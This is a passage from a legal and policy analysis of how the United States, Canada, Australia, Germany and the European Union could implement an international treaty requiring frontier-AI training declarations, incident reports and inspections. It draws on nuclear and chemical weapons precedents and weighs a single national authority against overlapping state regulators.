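*Murphy* makes the argument harder. The closest disputes concern 8 U.S.C. 1373, a federal law that stops states and cities from forbidding their officials to share people's immigration status with federal authorities. California's side argued in a 2018 filing, reproduced in Justia's *United States of America v. State of California et al*, that the law was unconstitutional on its face after *Murphy* because it regulates only state actors. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia took a similar view in 2021. The appeals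 court in New York had rejected a challenge to the law in 1999, before *Murphy*.

California, New York and Illinois fall under three different federal appeals courts, so an order to the offices in all three states could be upheld in one state and struck down in another until the Supreme Court ruled.

Congress could improve its chances by applying the duty to everyone who holds a report of a critical safety incident, including the developer, its auditors and any state office, which would make the law more like the drivers' records law in *Condon*. A sceptical judge might answer that *Condon* mostly concerned limits on disclosure, while this law would require holders to hand over reports, and that the states hold these reports as regulators rather than as sellers of data.

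A subpoena may be the stronger tool. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California held that federal drug law overrode an Oregon rule requiring the Drug Enforcement Administration to get a court order before it obtained records from the state's prescription database. Congress could give the national authority a similar power to demand documents from anyone who has them. A subpoena would still be a slow way to meet a 72-hour deadline. The reports also might not be worth a legal dispute, since Cal OES may have only a date and a few sentences about an incident, and the company has the logs.

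### The Agreement States

State offices in the United States have voluntarily done federal regulatory work for decades. Under section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, added in 1959, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can hand part of its licensing to a state by agreement with the governor. Indiana became the 41st "Agreement State" on 24 September 2026 and took over about 213 licences for radioactive materials in hospitals, universities and industry, as reported in *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026).

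The states now do most of this work. The NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) lists 14,916 of the country's 16,740 materials licences under Agreement States as of March. California had 1,563, New York 1,081 and Illinois 483.

The NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026) prints the proposed agreement with the state. A state must show that its programme adequately protects health and safety and is compatible with the NRC's. Indiana copied most of the relevant federal rules into its code and assigned the equivalent of four full-time professional and technical staff. NRC staff found a few inconsistencies in the state's regulations, which Indiana promised to fix. The NRC keeps control of reactors, uranium enrichment, imports and exports, and any quantity of nuclear material large enough to sustain a chain reaction. It also keeps its power to make rules in the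 state for the common defence and security.

In one article of their agreement, the NRC and the state promise to keep each other informed of accidents and other events that may have wider implications. That article would be useful in an AI agreement almost as written. Under SB 53, California "may" share an incident report but does not have to.

After signing an agreement with a state, the NRC continues to review the state's programme, normally every four years. The NRC's *Introduction to the Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* describes the process. A team of federal and state staff looks at staffing, the backlog and quality of inspections, licensing decisions, and how the office handles incidents and complaints. A board of senior NRC officials and one state representative then considers whether the programme is adequate, adequate but in need of improvement, or inadequate.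 The NRC's own materials programme goes through nearly the same review, which probably makes the states more willing to accept theirs.

The NRC can put a state on probation if its programme performs poorly. Georgia was the first, in August 2013, after the NRC found deficiencies in its programme (NRC, 2013). Mississippi followed in September 2022. The NRC later judged that Mississippi had made significant progress, but continued to hold calls every two months and receive regular status reports.

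If that fails, the NRC can suspend or end the agreement after notice and a hearing. In an emergency, it can suspend the agreement at once if the state has failed to deal with the danger. The power to take the work back exists mainly as a threat. Only Idaho has given up its agreement, after 22 years, according to *NRC & Agreement States*, a set of slides by Kock, a senior NRC official.

None of this violates the anti-commandeering rule, because a state can decline. Nine still do, and the NRC licenses users there directly.

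### Where the nuclear treaty reports go

The Agreement States are a less suitable model for sharing treaty work than they first appear, as the paperwork for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The United States has nuclear weapons, but in 1967 it offered to accept similar inspections of its civilian sites to encourage other countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later accepted an Additional Protocol, which widened the reporting.

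The American rules are in Part 75 of the NRC's regulations, published as eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*. They apply to anyone licensed by the NRC "or an Agreement State". Whichever government issued the licence, the route is federal:

1. The company sends its reports to the NRC, on federal forms.
2. The NRC passes the information to the IAEA.
3. When the IAEA wants to inspect, it notifies the State Department. The NRC then tells the company in writing as soon as it can.
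4. An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors throughout the visit.

The company must refuse entry to anyone whose credentials the NRC has not confirmed. If someone claiming to be an inspector arrives unannounced, the company must telephone the NRC and has an hour to check the visitor's credentials. State officials have no part in these steps.

A company licensed by a state must still meet the treaty's requirements. The NRC cannot amend a state-issued licence, so it binds the holder with a federal order under a separate NRC rule, *Compliance with requirements of US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. Congress had reserved the power to make such orders in section 274.

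State offices have one small job. The NRC's *Reminder to Share Information on Additional Protocol Forms with Licensees* asks them to remind their licence holders about the forms. The deadline for the latest round was 31 January 2026, according to the NRC's *Agreement State Action Items and Due Dates for 2026* (2026).

Part 75 also lets a company ask the NRC not to send a particularly sensitive document to the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, the document stays at a place in the United States where inspectors can read it. AI developers would surely want the same treatment for training methods and security logs, and a federal official would have to weigh each request against the country's treaty duties.

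The operation is small. The NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations* counts 256 licence holders eligible for the main inspection agreement, of which the IAEA had chosen four. It estimates that reporting and record-keeping cost companies about $1 million a year and take 518 hours of the NRC's professional staff time.

Those figures make the system look like a better model for AI than it is. The IAEA has little reason to send inspectors to a country that is allowed to have nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty's inspectors would want to visit American companies more than almost any others. The United States also excludes sites of direct national security significance from the nuclear rules, and other members might not accept a similarly broad exclusion for AI.

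The order in which the United States put the Additional Protocol into effect is a better precedent. Congress passed the implementing act in 2006. The NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) extended reporting and access requirements to certain NRC and state licence holders. The rule took effect on 23 December 2008, and the protocol came into force the following month. By contrast, the chemical convention's rules for industry came 32 months after ratification.

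### What would carry over to AI

Direct reporting from companies to the federal regulator is the part of the nuclear system that transfers best to AI. Congress could leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in place and still require every frontier developer to send treaty reports to the national authority, with a copy to the state if it wants one. This would avoid the constitutional argument over state files.

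The case for handing regulation to the states under federal supervision is much weaker for frontier AI than for radioactive materials. The NRC gains a great deal from sharing its work because radioactive materials are in thousands of clinics, factories and universities that local inspectors can reach by car. Frontier developers are few, and most of the largest have their headquarters in California, so the federal government would not need 41 state partners to keep track of them.

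Concentration also makes supervision riskier. When the NRC put Georgia on probation, every other state's programme carried on. If California were the main regulator of frontier AI and its office failed a review, most of the industry would be affected, and the federal agency might not have staff able to take over. The NRC's staff, by contrast, know the work they would be taking back, because even without Indiana the agency still handles roughly 1,600 materials licences of its own, as well as the reactors.

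The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) never gave the states authority over reactors, the most dangerous part of its work. A model near the frontier is more like a reactor than a hospital's radiation source, at least in that a single failure could do harm far outside the state. If AI regulation followed the same division, the federal government would regulate frontier training, and the states would regulate the many ordinary businesses that use AI.

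The federal government has a weaker bargaining position in AI than under Section 274, which lets it offer a governor some of the power it already holds. The states acted first in AI, and there is no federal programme to hand over. Congress could change that by setting a federal ceiling that displaces the three states' reporting rules, and letting the Commerce Department return defined tasks to any state that met its standards. California would then have a reason to sign an agreement with strict terms, such as forwarding every report within 12 hours, because it would regain powers that it now holds without one.

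Geography also limits what state offices could do during inspections. Under the illustrative treaty, inspectors go to declared sites, and a California company may train its models outside the state. OpenAI uses a very large data centre complex in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built its main one in Memphis, Tennessee. Officials from Cal OES would have no authority at either site, while a federal escort with a federal warrant would have the same authority at both.

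State staff could still help less formally, by explaining a company's earlier filings to a federal team or lending an engineer for a visit in California. Local emergency services would also have to respond if an incident put people in danger. A memorandum could cover all of this, and the treaty would not depend on it.

### Can a state deal with foreign bodies itself?

Two provisions of the Constitution affect whether California could report directly to the treaty organisation if Washington did nothing. The first forbids states to enter into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and Congress cannot waive that ban, so California could not join the illustrative treaty. The second, the Compact Clause, lets a state make an "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power if Congress consents.

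Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has read the Compact Clause to require Congress's consent only for agreements that tend to increase the states' political power at the expense of federal supremacy. A literal reading would require a vote in Congress for every memorandum between a governor and a foreign ministry. The 1893 case and most later ones involved agreements between American states, so it is less certain how far the exception covers agreements with foreign governments.

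The best modern test is *United States v. California* (2020). California caps greenhouse gas emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. It had linked its market to Quebec's so that companies in either place could use permits from both. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the state was conducting its own foreign policy.

Judge William Shubb, of the federal trial court in Sacramento, ruled for California in two stages. In March 2020 he held that the link was neither a forbidden treaty nor a compact that needed consent, because it created no joint body with power over the two governments and each could change its own rules or leave. Ontario had joined the market in January 2018 and left within months. In July he rejected the claim that the link intruded on federal foreign policy, because he found no clear federal policy that it contradicted. The federal government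 appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the case in 2021, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning.

An agreement to exchange AI incident reports could have the same features. California would keep its own law, either side could leave, and no joint body would give orders. But I think it would be harder to defend than the carbon link. Reports about stolen model weights or AI-run cyberattacks concern national security much more directly than emission permits do. The current administration has also publicly rejected global governance of AI, so its lawyers would at least have a policy to cite. If California promised to admit an international organisation's inspectors, the agreement would begin to look like a treaty, which the Constitution forbids states to make.

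State law is an obstacle too, because the legislature would have to add foreign recipients to SB 53 before Cal OES could promise anything useful.

US states already sign more limited agreements with foreign governments. Britain has signed trade memoranda with several of them since 2022, starting with Indiana. No state appears to have agreed to exchange reports of frontier AI incidents with a foreign government or AI institute. An agreement between California and Britain's AI Security Institute to compare testing methods would probably raise few legal problems, because it would not reveal company secrets or bind either side.

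California, New York and Illinois could also agree to run one reporting portal with one form, which would give a national authority one office to contact instead of three. They probably would not need Congress's consent. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a compact that Congress had never approved, which set up a joint commission to audit companies' taxes, because the commission had no powers that the member states lacked and any state could leave. A shared portal would also need a single deadline, and if the states chose California's 15 days, reports could reach the national authority later than under New York's deadline.

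## How Canada, Australia, Germany and the European Union divide the task

In the United States, *Missouri v. Holland* lets Congress pass laws to carry out a treaty even on subjects that would otherwise belong to the states. Other federations have different rules, and a central government that cannot legislate for its own treaties will struggle to run a national authority alone. Canada's courts hold that signing a treaty does not expand the federal parliament's powers, while Australia's hold that it expands them considerably. Germany has never settled the question and relies on an agreement between its federal and state governments.

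### Canada's Labour Conventions rule

Canada's constitution of 1867 lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament and the provinces may each legislate. It was written for a British colony, so the only treaties it provided for were the British Empire's, which section 132 let the federal Parliament carry out. By the 1930s Canada was signing its own treaties, which the constitution did not mention.

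*POGG and Treaties* (van Ert, 2020) recounts how the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, changed course within five years. In 1932 it upheld federal control of radio, partly because Canada had signed a radiotelegraph convention and needed one law binding everyone in the country. The ruling seemed to let the federal cabinet take a subject from the provinces by signing a treaty about it. In 1935 Canada ratified three labour conventions, and Parliament passed laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages to carry them out. The government admitted that these subjects belonged to the provinces unless some federal power covered them.

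The Privy Council struck down all three laws in *The Attorney General of Canada v The Attorney General of Ontario* (1937), better known as the Labour Conventions case. Lord Atkin wrote that, for the purpose of dividing powers, "there is no such thing as treaty legislation as such". The federal cabinet may make any promise to other countries, but only the provincial legislatures can pass the laws needed to keep a promise on a provincial subject. The decision infuriated English-speaking Canadian commentators, but the Supreme Court of Canada has kept to the rule ever since, with some wavering.

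The rule gives the provinces something close to a veto. Canada can legally ratify a treaty without their consent, but it would be answerable to other countries for promises the federal government might be unable to keep. When a treaty affects provincial laws, the cabinet's policy is therefore to wait until every province and territory supports ratification, according to *Canada's Approach to the Treaty-Making Process* (Barnett, 2021). A single province can delay ratification under this policy, though the cabinet could abandon it and accept the risk.

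Barnett gives the example of AbitibiBowater, a forest products company that Canada's federal government agreed to compensate under the North American Free Trade Agreement because of what the government of Newfoundland and Labrador had done to it. To limit such liability, Canada sometimes asks for a federal clause, or it may stay out of a treaty altogether. Cheffins, writing when Australia's powers were also in doubt, observed that Canada and Australia had usually been very cautious about international agreements because they might not be able to carry them out.

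### Whether Canada's Parliament could regulate frontier AI

Canada has no law on frontier training. The federal bill that came closest, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that a newer bill, C-34, would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly. That bill does not address frontier training. If Canada joined the illustrative treaty, Parliament would need a power that covered declarations, incident reports and inspections. Three powers are plausible candidates.

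The criminal law power lets Parliament prohibit and punish dangerous conduct, which suits a ban on undeclared training runs. It is a weaker basis for a statute that leaves most of the detail to officials. *Anchoring AI legislation in criminal law puts it in a 'precarious position'* (Macnab, 2023) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute made this criticism of the bill that died. A statute for the illustrative treaty could largely avoid the problem, because the treaty fixes the threshold and the deadlines, and Parliament could write them into the offence.

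The federal power over trade and commerce looks broad on its face, as Administrative Law Matters notes in *Regulatory Authority in Canada*, but judges have read it more narrowly. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let Parliament take over securities regulation from the provinces. But it suggested that Parliament could manage risks to the whole financial system and collect national data, and in 2018 it approved a draft law built on that idea. A law to collect declarations of training runs and reports of serious incidents would share much with the 2018 draft.

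Parliament also has a residual power to make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada, which extends to matters of national concern. In *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada relied on this power to uphold minimum national prices for greenhouse gas emissions. The vote was six to three, and Chief Justice Richard Wagner set out a three-step test, as reported in Canadian Lawyer's *Majority finds matter is of national concern*. The matter must concern the country as a whole. It must also be single, distinct and indivisible, which depends partly on whether the provinces could deal with it themselves. Finally, federal control must not reduce provincial powers too much.

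A treaty can help satisfy this test, but it does not decide the outcome. Van Ert concludes from the earlier cases that treaty obligations are relevant evidence of national concern. If they were decisive, the federal cabinet could again enlarge Parliament's powers by entering into treaties.

Alex Macfarlane, one of the Toronto researchers, favoured the national concern power because AI is so pervasive, but that may be a weakness in court. Hospitals, schools and employers all use AI, so it is hard to describe as a single distinct matter, and a federal law covering all of it would take over much of the provinces' jurisdiction. A federal law limited to training runs above 10^26 operations would have a much better chance of being upheld, because those runs are rare by comparison and a province that failed to monitor them could endanger people in all the others.

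Canada's federal government and provinces can both regulate a matter of national concern, with federal law prevailing in a conflict, according to Torys' *Supreme Court upholds Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021). So if Parliament regulated frontier AI on that basis, Quebec, for example, could keep its own incident-reporting rule. The Labour Conventions rule therefore looks like a smaller obstacle to a frontier AI treaty than to a treaty on uses such as AI in hiring or schools, where provincial consent would matter a great deal.

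### Australia's external affairs power

Section 51 of the Australian constitution gives the federal Parliament power over "external affairs" without defining the term. The leading case on its meaning arose from a plan by Tasmania's state-owned Hydro-Electric Commission to dam a river in a wilderness on the World Heritage List. A new federal government opposed the dam, and in 1983 Parliament passed an act to protect the area under the World Heritage Convention. In April that year the government asked the High Court for an injunction. On 1 July the judges largely upheld the federal laws by four votes to three, as Environmental Law Australia records, and Tasmania had to give up the dam.

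In the Tasmanian Dam case (1983), a majority of Australia's High Court held that Parliament can pass a law to carry out a genuine treaty obligation even if the subject would otherwise belong to the states. The federal clause in the World Heritage Convention did not protect Tasmania, because it protects a state only where the national parliament lacks jurisdiction.

Fisher, in *External Affairs and Federalism in the Tasmanian Dam Case*, explains that the majority applied ordinary rules of interpretation to the words of the constitution, while the minority reasoned from the federal nature of the country. The minority worried that, because countries now make treaties on almost everything, a power to carry out any treaty could eventually reach almost every subject the states have. In defence of the decision, *The External Affairs Power* (1984) called it absurd for the federal government to have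 unlimited power to make agreements for Australia without a matching power to perform them.

The wide view prevailed in the High Court's later cases, but the power has limits. The law must be a reasonable means of carrying out the treaty, and the judges upheld the 1983 act only in part. In 1996 the court added that the treaty must be specific enough to direct what its members should do. A vague promise to make AI safe might therefore support very little legislation, while the three duties in the illustrative treaty would easily be specific enough. Parliament must also respect the rest of the constitution. For example, it may take property only on just terms, and it may not cripple a state's ability to govern itself.

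Australia might not need the treaty power to regulate AI companies. The court also relied on federal power over corporations, and it treated the Hydro-Electric Commission as a trading corporation even though a state owned it (Australian Constitution Centre, 2023). A private AI developer would more easily count as a trading corporation.

Some in Canada's debate favour the Australian approach. Strom and Finkle compared the two countries in the 1990s and urged Canada to follow Australia's High Court. However, the approach weakens the Australian states. Federal governments have consulted them more formally about treaties since 1996, but a state that objects to a treaty can only argue against it.

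India's constitution contains the clearest grant of power to the centre, because Article 253 lets the national parliament pass any law to carry out a treaty or even a decision of an international conference. Parliament used it in 1986 to pass a national environment law that followed from the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm.

### Germany's Lindau Agreement

Article 32 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes foreign relations a federal matter, but requires the federal government to consult a state before making a treaty that affects that state's special circumstances. It also lets the states make their own treaties on subjects where they can legislate, with the federal government's consent. The article leaves unclear whether the federal government may also make treaties on those subjects, and German lawyers still disagree about this.

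In 1933 Germany signed a treaty with the Vatican that protected Catholic schools, and in 1954 the state of Lower Saxony passed a school law that the federal government considered a breach. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgement of the Second Senate of 26 March 1957* (1957) found that the treaty's school provisions could still be in force but that the states had no duty towards the federation to follow them, because the Basic Law gave the states control of schools. Germany could therefore have a treaty obligation that it could not make its states meet, much as Canada could after 1937.

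In November 1957 the federal government and the states reached a compromise, the Lindau Agreement. Neither side gave up its legal position. The terms appear in a paper by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Fragen zum sog. Lindauer Abkommen und der Ständigen Vertragskommission der Länder* (2016):

- The states accept federal treaties on certain subjects where the division of power is doubtful, such as trade and shipping.
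- If a treaty would create duties on a subject that belongs exclusively to the states, the federal government should obtain their agreement before the treaty becomes binding, and should involve them early in preparing it.
- If a treaty touches the states' essential interests in some other way, the federal government informs them as early as possible so that they can say what they want.

A Permanent Treaty Commission of state representatives speaks for the states in these talks. It decides by unanimity, so each of the 16 states has considerable power to delay.

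Scholars describe the agreement in opposite ways. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a political foundation, stresses that the federation may not sign such treaties without the states' unanimous consent. The article *In the Name of Cooperation* presents the agreement as a transfer of significant power over foreign relations from the states to the federation. Both descriptions are fair, since the states let the federation negotiate for them and received a say over the result. But the foundation makes the agreement sound firmer than its text, which says only that the federal government "should" obtain the states' consent. The agreement's exact legal force remains unsettled.

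In Germany, an AI treaty would probably need little consent from the states. The Basic Law lets the federation legislate on business and industry, so the states could expect to be told early about rules for AI companies. The federation might need their agreement if the treaty also covered schools, broadcasting or ordinary policing.

Germany can also use state offices much more easily than the United States can. Under the Basic Law the states normally administer federal laws, so a federal statute can assign work to their officials, which the US Supreme Court forbade in *Printz*. The German parliament can also create a federal office for a subject on which it may legislate. A German national authority could therefore use state staff, its own staff, or both.

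### Three chemical weapons authorities

Canada, Australia and Germany set up central offices for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and none gave its provinces or states a formal role in the reporting chain.

| Country | National authority | Who deals with the companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | An office in the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada | The same office |
| Australia | Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, under the foreign minister | The same office, which also issues permits to chemical plants |
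| Germany | Federal Foreign Office | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control |

Canada's provinces regulate much of what a chemical company does, including most workplace safety, but the implementing act that the federal Parliament passed in 1995 gave the provinces none of the treaty work. A ban on weapons, backed by criminal penalties, is well within federal power, and the duty to file declarations supports the ban. Australia and Germany passed their acts in 1994. All three countries legislated before they ratified the treaty, unlike the United States.

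This suggests that the constitutional differences matter less than the court cases imply when a security treaty is aimed at a few companies. The chemical weapons precedent isn't perfect for AI, because every country agreed that nobody should have those weapons. An AI treaty would regulate a lawful and very profitable activity, so a province that wanted data centres might fight the federal law implementing it.

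### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 27 members are sovereign countries rather than states in a federation. Each could join an AI treaty in its own name, so each might have to designate a national authority. But the members have already given the European Commission, the Union's executive, most of the power over the companies that such a treaty would cover.

The Union's AI Act divides enforcement by type of product. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office, and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine their providers. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Each country must name at least one market surveillance authority and choose a single point of contact, but it can divide the work among many authorities, as Ireland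 did when it named 15 in 2025.

The Commission is better placed than any American office to carry out the illustrative treaty. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the treaty's threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Providers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company could follow the code and still miss the treaty's 72-hour deadline.

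The Act also applies to models placed on the European market, whereas the treaty covers activity on a country's territory. The Commission supervises a model trained in Texas and sold in France, but it might have no authority over one trained in France and never put on the European market. The Act excludes models used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It lets the Commission examine a model's source code but gives no express right to enter the data centre where the model was trained. The Union would need a further law before treaty inspectors could rely on the Commission to get them into a data centre.

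### Treaties that the Union and its members both sign

The European Union can make treaties alone on subjects where it has exclusive power. This includes treaties that would affect common rules the Union has already adopted, so the AI Act gives it a strong claim to negotiate on commercial models. For example, the Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in its own name. But national security remains the responsibility of each member country. A treaty that also covered military models, or let inspectors into government computing centres, would probably have to be a mixed agreement, which both the Union and its members join.

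Other countries then need to know whom to hold responsible, so the Union usually makes a declaration of competence, which lists the subjects that belong to the Union and those that belong to its members. For example, when the Union's predecessor joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1998, it declared that it had exclusive power over the conservation of fish stocks and shared power over some other matters, such as marine pollution. Any party to the convention may ask who is responsible for a matter. If the Union and its members fail to answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they become jointly liable.

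An AI treaty would benefit from that last rule. Without it, the Commission could say a late incident report concerned national security, while the member country could say it concerned a commercial model. The declaration is less dependable, because the Union's powers grow as it passes new laws and it rarely updates old declarations.

Mixed agreements are also slow. Every member must ratify before the whole agreement takes effect, and some need domestic approval first. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of the Union's trade agreement with Canada, because the Belgian government could not sign without its regions' consent. The Union has applied most of that agreement provisionally since 2017. An AI treaty could also allow provisional application of the parts within the Union's power.

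In Germany, mixed agreements have renewed an old argument about Article 32. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, legal scholars disagree about the parts of such a treaty that fall to the member countries and, inside Germany, to the states. Some think the Lindau procedure applies to those parts as it would to any other treaty. Others think the whole agreement counts as European Union business, on which the states take part through the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents their governments. The difference matters because the Permanent Treaty Commission needs unanimity.

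### Euratom's inspectors

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has done the work of a shared national authority for decades. It is legally separate from the Union but has the same members and uses the same Commission. Under Euratom's 1957 founding treaty, the Commission checks that companies do not divert civilian nuclear material from its declared use.

In 1973 Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA that took effect in 1977. A nuclear company in Belgium sends its accounts of nuclear material to the Commission's safeguards staff in Luxembourg, who check them and pass them to the IAEA in Vienna. Inspectors from both bodies visit the plant, often together. The Belgian government may send someone to accompany the Commission's inspectors if this does not delay them. If a company refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the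 Union's Court of Justice for an order.

The Commission can also punish a company directly. In 1990 it placed a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after the company mistakenly sent nuclear material to the United States. No American federal agency has comparable power over a frontier AI developer.

Other countries worried at first that Europeans would be inspecting themselves. The 1973 agreement between Euratom and the IAEA therefore requires the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings and lets it make its own measurements. If the Commission checked European AI developers, an AI treaty organisation would need the same right, because EU member states also want those developers to succeed.

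Euratom's safeguards exclude material for defence, so they do not cover France's weapons programme. When the Union's members accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, Euratom became responsible for some declarations and the national governments for others. Several governments delegated their declarations to the Commission, while others made their own. The IAEA could work with either choice because the protocol specified who was responsible for each declaration.

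Members also come to depend on the central office. Britain left Euratom in January 2020. When the transition period ended that December, it lost the Commission's inspectors, and its own nuclear regulator had to be ready to run a domestic safeguards system. An EU country that relied entirely on the AI Office would face the same difficulty if it left the Union or if the Commission neglected the work.

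### What makes a single authority easy, and who pays

A single national authority is easy to create where the constitution lets the central government carry out treaties, as in India and Australia, but direct central power over companies seems to matter more. Canada's federal parliament has no general power to pass laws to carry out treaties, yet one federal office runs the country's chemical weapons authority because other federal powers were enough. The European Commission, although it is not a national government, can supervise general-purpose models because the AI Act gives it authority over the companies' duties.

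Under Australia's system, Tasmania lost a project that its elected government wanted. Canadian provinces and German states keep more control over their own areas of responsibility, but the rest of the country may have to wait for the most reluctant of them to agree. That delay comes mostly before ratification, when no treaty deadline is running, and a province that has agreed in advance has less reason to obstruct later. For a treaty that requires reporting within 72 hours, a year of argument before ratification could be better than a few days' delay with every incident.

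The United States is closer to Australia than to Canada on this question, though Congress has yet to use its power over frontier developers.

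## Whether one national authority is needed

Canada, Australia and Germany each gave their central government the whole job of carrying out the chemical weapons treaty. That experience suggests an argument for overriding state frontier AI laws in the United States:

1. A treaty needs one body that answers for the country.
2. A body can answer only for what it controls.
3. State regulators put part of the information and enforcement outside that body's control.
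4. State frontier AI laws should therefore give way to federal law.

The argument is a reconstruction, because no country has yet had to carry out an AI treaty with inspections. It has some force, since the first premise is nearly right and the third describes the United States today, but the conclusion is stronger than the premises support.

### What one body has to do

"Answering for the country" could mean four different jobs:

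- being the contact point that receives the treaty organisation's messages and replies to them;
- holding all the declarations and incident reports;
- making companies comply;
- taking the blame when the country breaks a promise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a single national office only as a contact point. In the United States, the State Department fills that role, while the Commerce Department receives the declarations and obtains the warrants. President Bill Clinton's 1999 order, reprinted by govinfo, sends suspected crimes to the FBI. To coordinate the two departments, the order required the State Department to approve Commerce's declaration rules before they were issued and to set the deadline for them.

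An inspection needs one person to make final decisions. Under BIS's *Part 716*, the Commerce official who leads the American host team decides whether an inspector's request to see a room or a record is reasonable. If two officials gave different answers, they could stop a visit that lasts only 24 hours.

The American split shows that one country can divide the four jobs, but it is weaker evidence that two governments can share them. The State and Commerce Departments both serve the President, who can settle disputes between them, but no one can do the same for the President and a governor. Euratom is a closer precedent because the European Commission and the national governments share responsibility for nuclear declarations, and the protocol specifies who is responsible for each one.

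International law holds the country responsible for a treaty breach, whichever office was at fault. Congress may still want one official it can question after a failure. That is a good reason to name a lead agency, but not to abolish the others.

### Control over companies or over states

The second premise misstates the law. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for an execution in Arizona, though the federal government did not control the state's governor. The premise is much better as advice on designing an office. In the Arizona case, the State Department merely forwarded the court's order to the governor, and an AI authority without powers might do the same with a request for an inspection.

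The national authority needs power over the company, and it can have this without power over the state. If federal law lets it demand the company's logs and enter the company's building, the authority can reply to the treaty organisation even if Cal OES never responds to its requests.

The third premise is right about where the reports are but wrong about the cause. If California, New York and Illinois repealed their laws, the national authority would gain nothing, because no federal law requires the reports and companies could stop writing them. Two offices can also hold the same report. Arnold and Llerena point out that most of the cost of the information comes from producing it, so once a company has done that, governments should pass it to the people who can act on it.

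State action can limit what a national authority can do in narrower cases, such as when a state forbids companies to show records to foreign inspectors or sues a company. A company defending itself against California's Attorney General, for example, will probably tell its engineers to say very little to visiting inspectors, because the state might obtain the inspectors' notes and use them in court.

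Congress could largely solve the lawsuit problem without overriding SB 53. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that kept certain road-safety data out of lawsuits, even in state courts. The law protected data that local governments had collected for a federal safety programme, but not records collected for other purposes. An AI statute could similarly protect what engineers tell treaty inspectors and leave California free to demand the original logs.

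The premises support a more modest conclusion, that Congress should give the national authority its own power over companies and override state rules that interfere with its work. This would also fit past practice better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain states whose rules would bind everyone else, or to use federal expertise, especially on security. All three reasons could apply to frontier AI, but Congress usually replaces the state rules it removes with a federal one.

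### The case for several regulators

Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, makes the broadest case for keeping the states involved. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, he argues that the country is far from agreeing on the aims of AI policy, and that federalism keeps any one institution from having complete control in the meantime. He doesn't assume that states will get it right. *Call for State Regulation of AI*, a short notice on federalism.org, quotes him as saying that a decentralised system is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure".

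Martin Landau gave the classic version of the resilience argument in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He compared overlapping agencies to the backup systems that engineers build into machines. If two offices each mishandle one report in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will mishandle the same report only once in a hundred.

This is harder to apply to AI incidents because every office depends on the same company to report them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies fail to report 20 of every 100 incidents and that each office mishandles a tenth of the reports it receives. One office would act properly on 72 incidents. With two offices, at least one would act properly on about 79. But if a wider definition of an incident halved the number that companies failed to report, a single office would act properly on 81. California, New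 York and Illinois share one definition, so an event outside it, as Cal OES judged the Hugging Face attack to be, could go unreported in all three.

A second office can also make the first one careless. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guarding nuclear sites, that people may relax when they expect someone else to catch a threat. Cal OES might stop reading reports closely if it knew that the federal government had copies.

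Recent history gives the argument for state regulators as a backup some support. California passed SB 53 eight months after Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's reporting rule for large training runs, and the state could enforce its own reporting duty even if the President objected. This one example proves little about how often a backup would matter, but it took only one change of President to produce it.

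States can also try out rules before Congress commits the whole country to them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares state bills with international rules and calls the states test beds for national policy. States have made different choices about outside evaluation, for example. In July 2025, California's legislature added to SB 53 a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before passing the bill. New York dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act, while Illinois kept one.

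So far, state experiments with AI laws have mostly shown what a legislature will pass. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed and that the more modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law. It will be harder to learn which rules prevent accidents, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If Illinois's audits make that model safer, New Yorkers benefit too, and researchers have no unaudited group for comparison.

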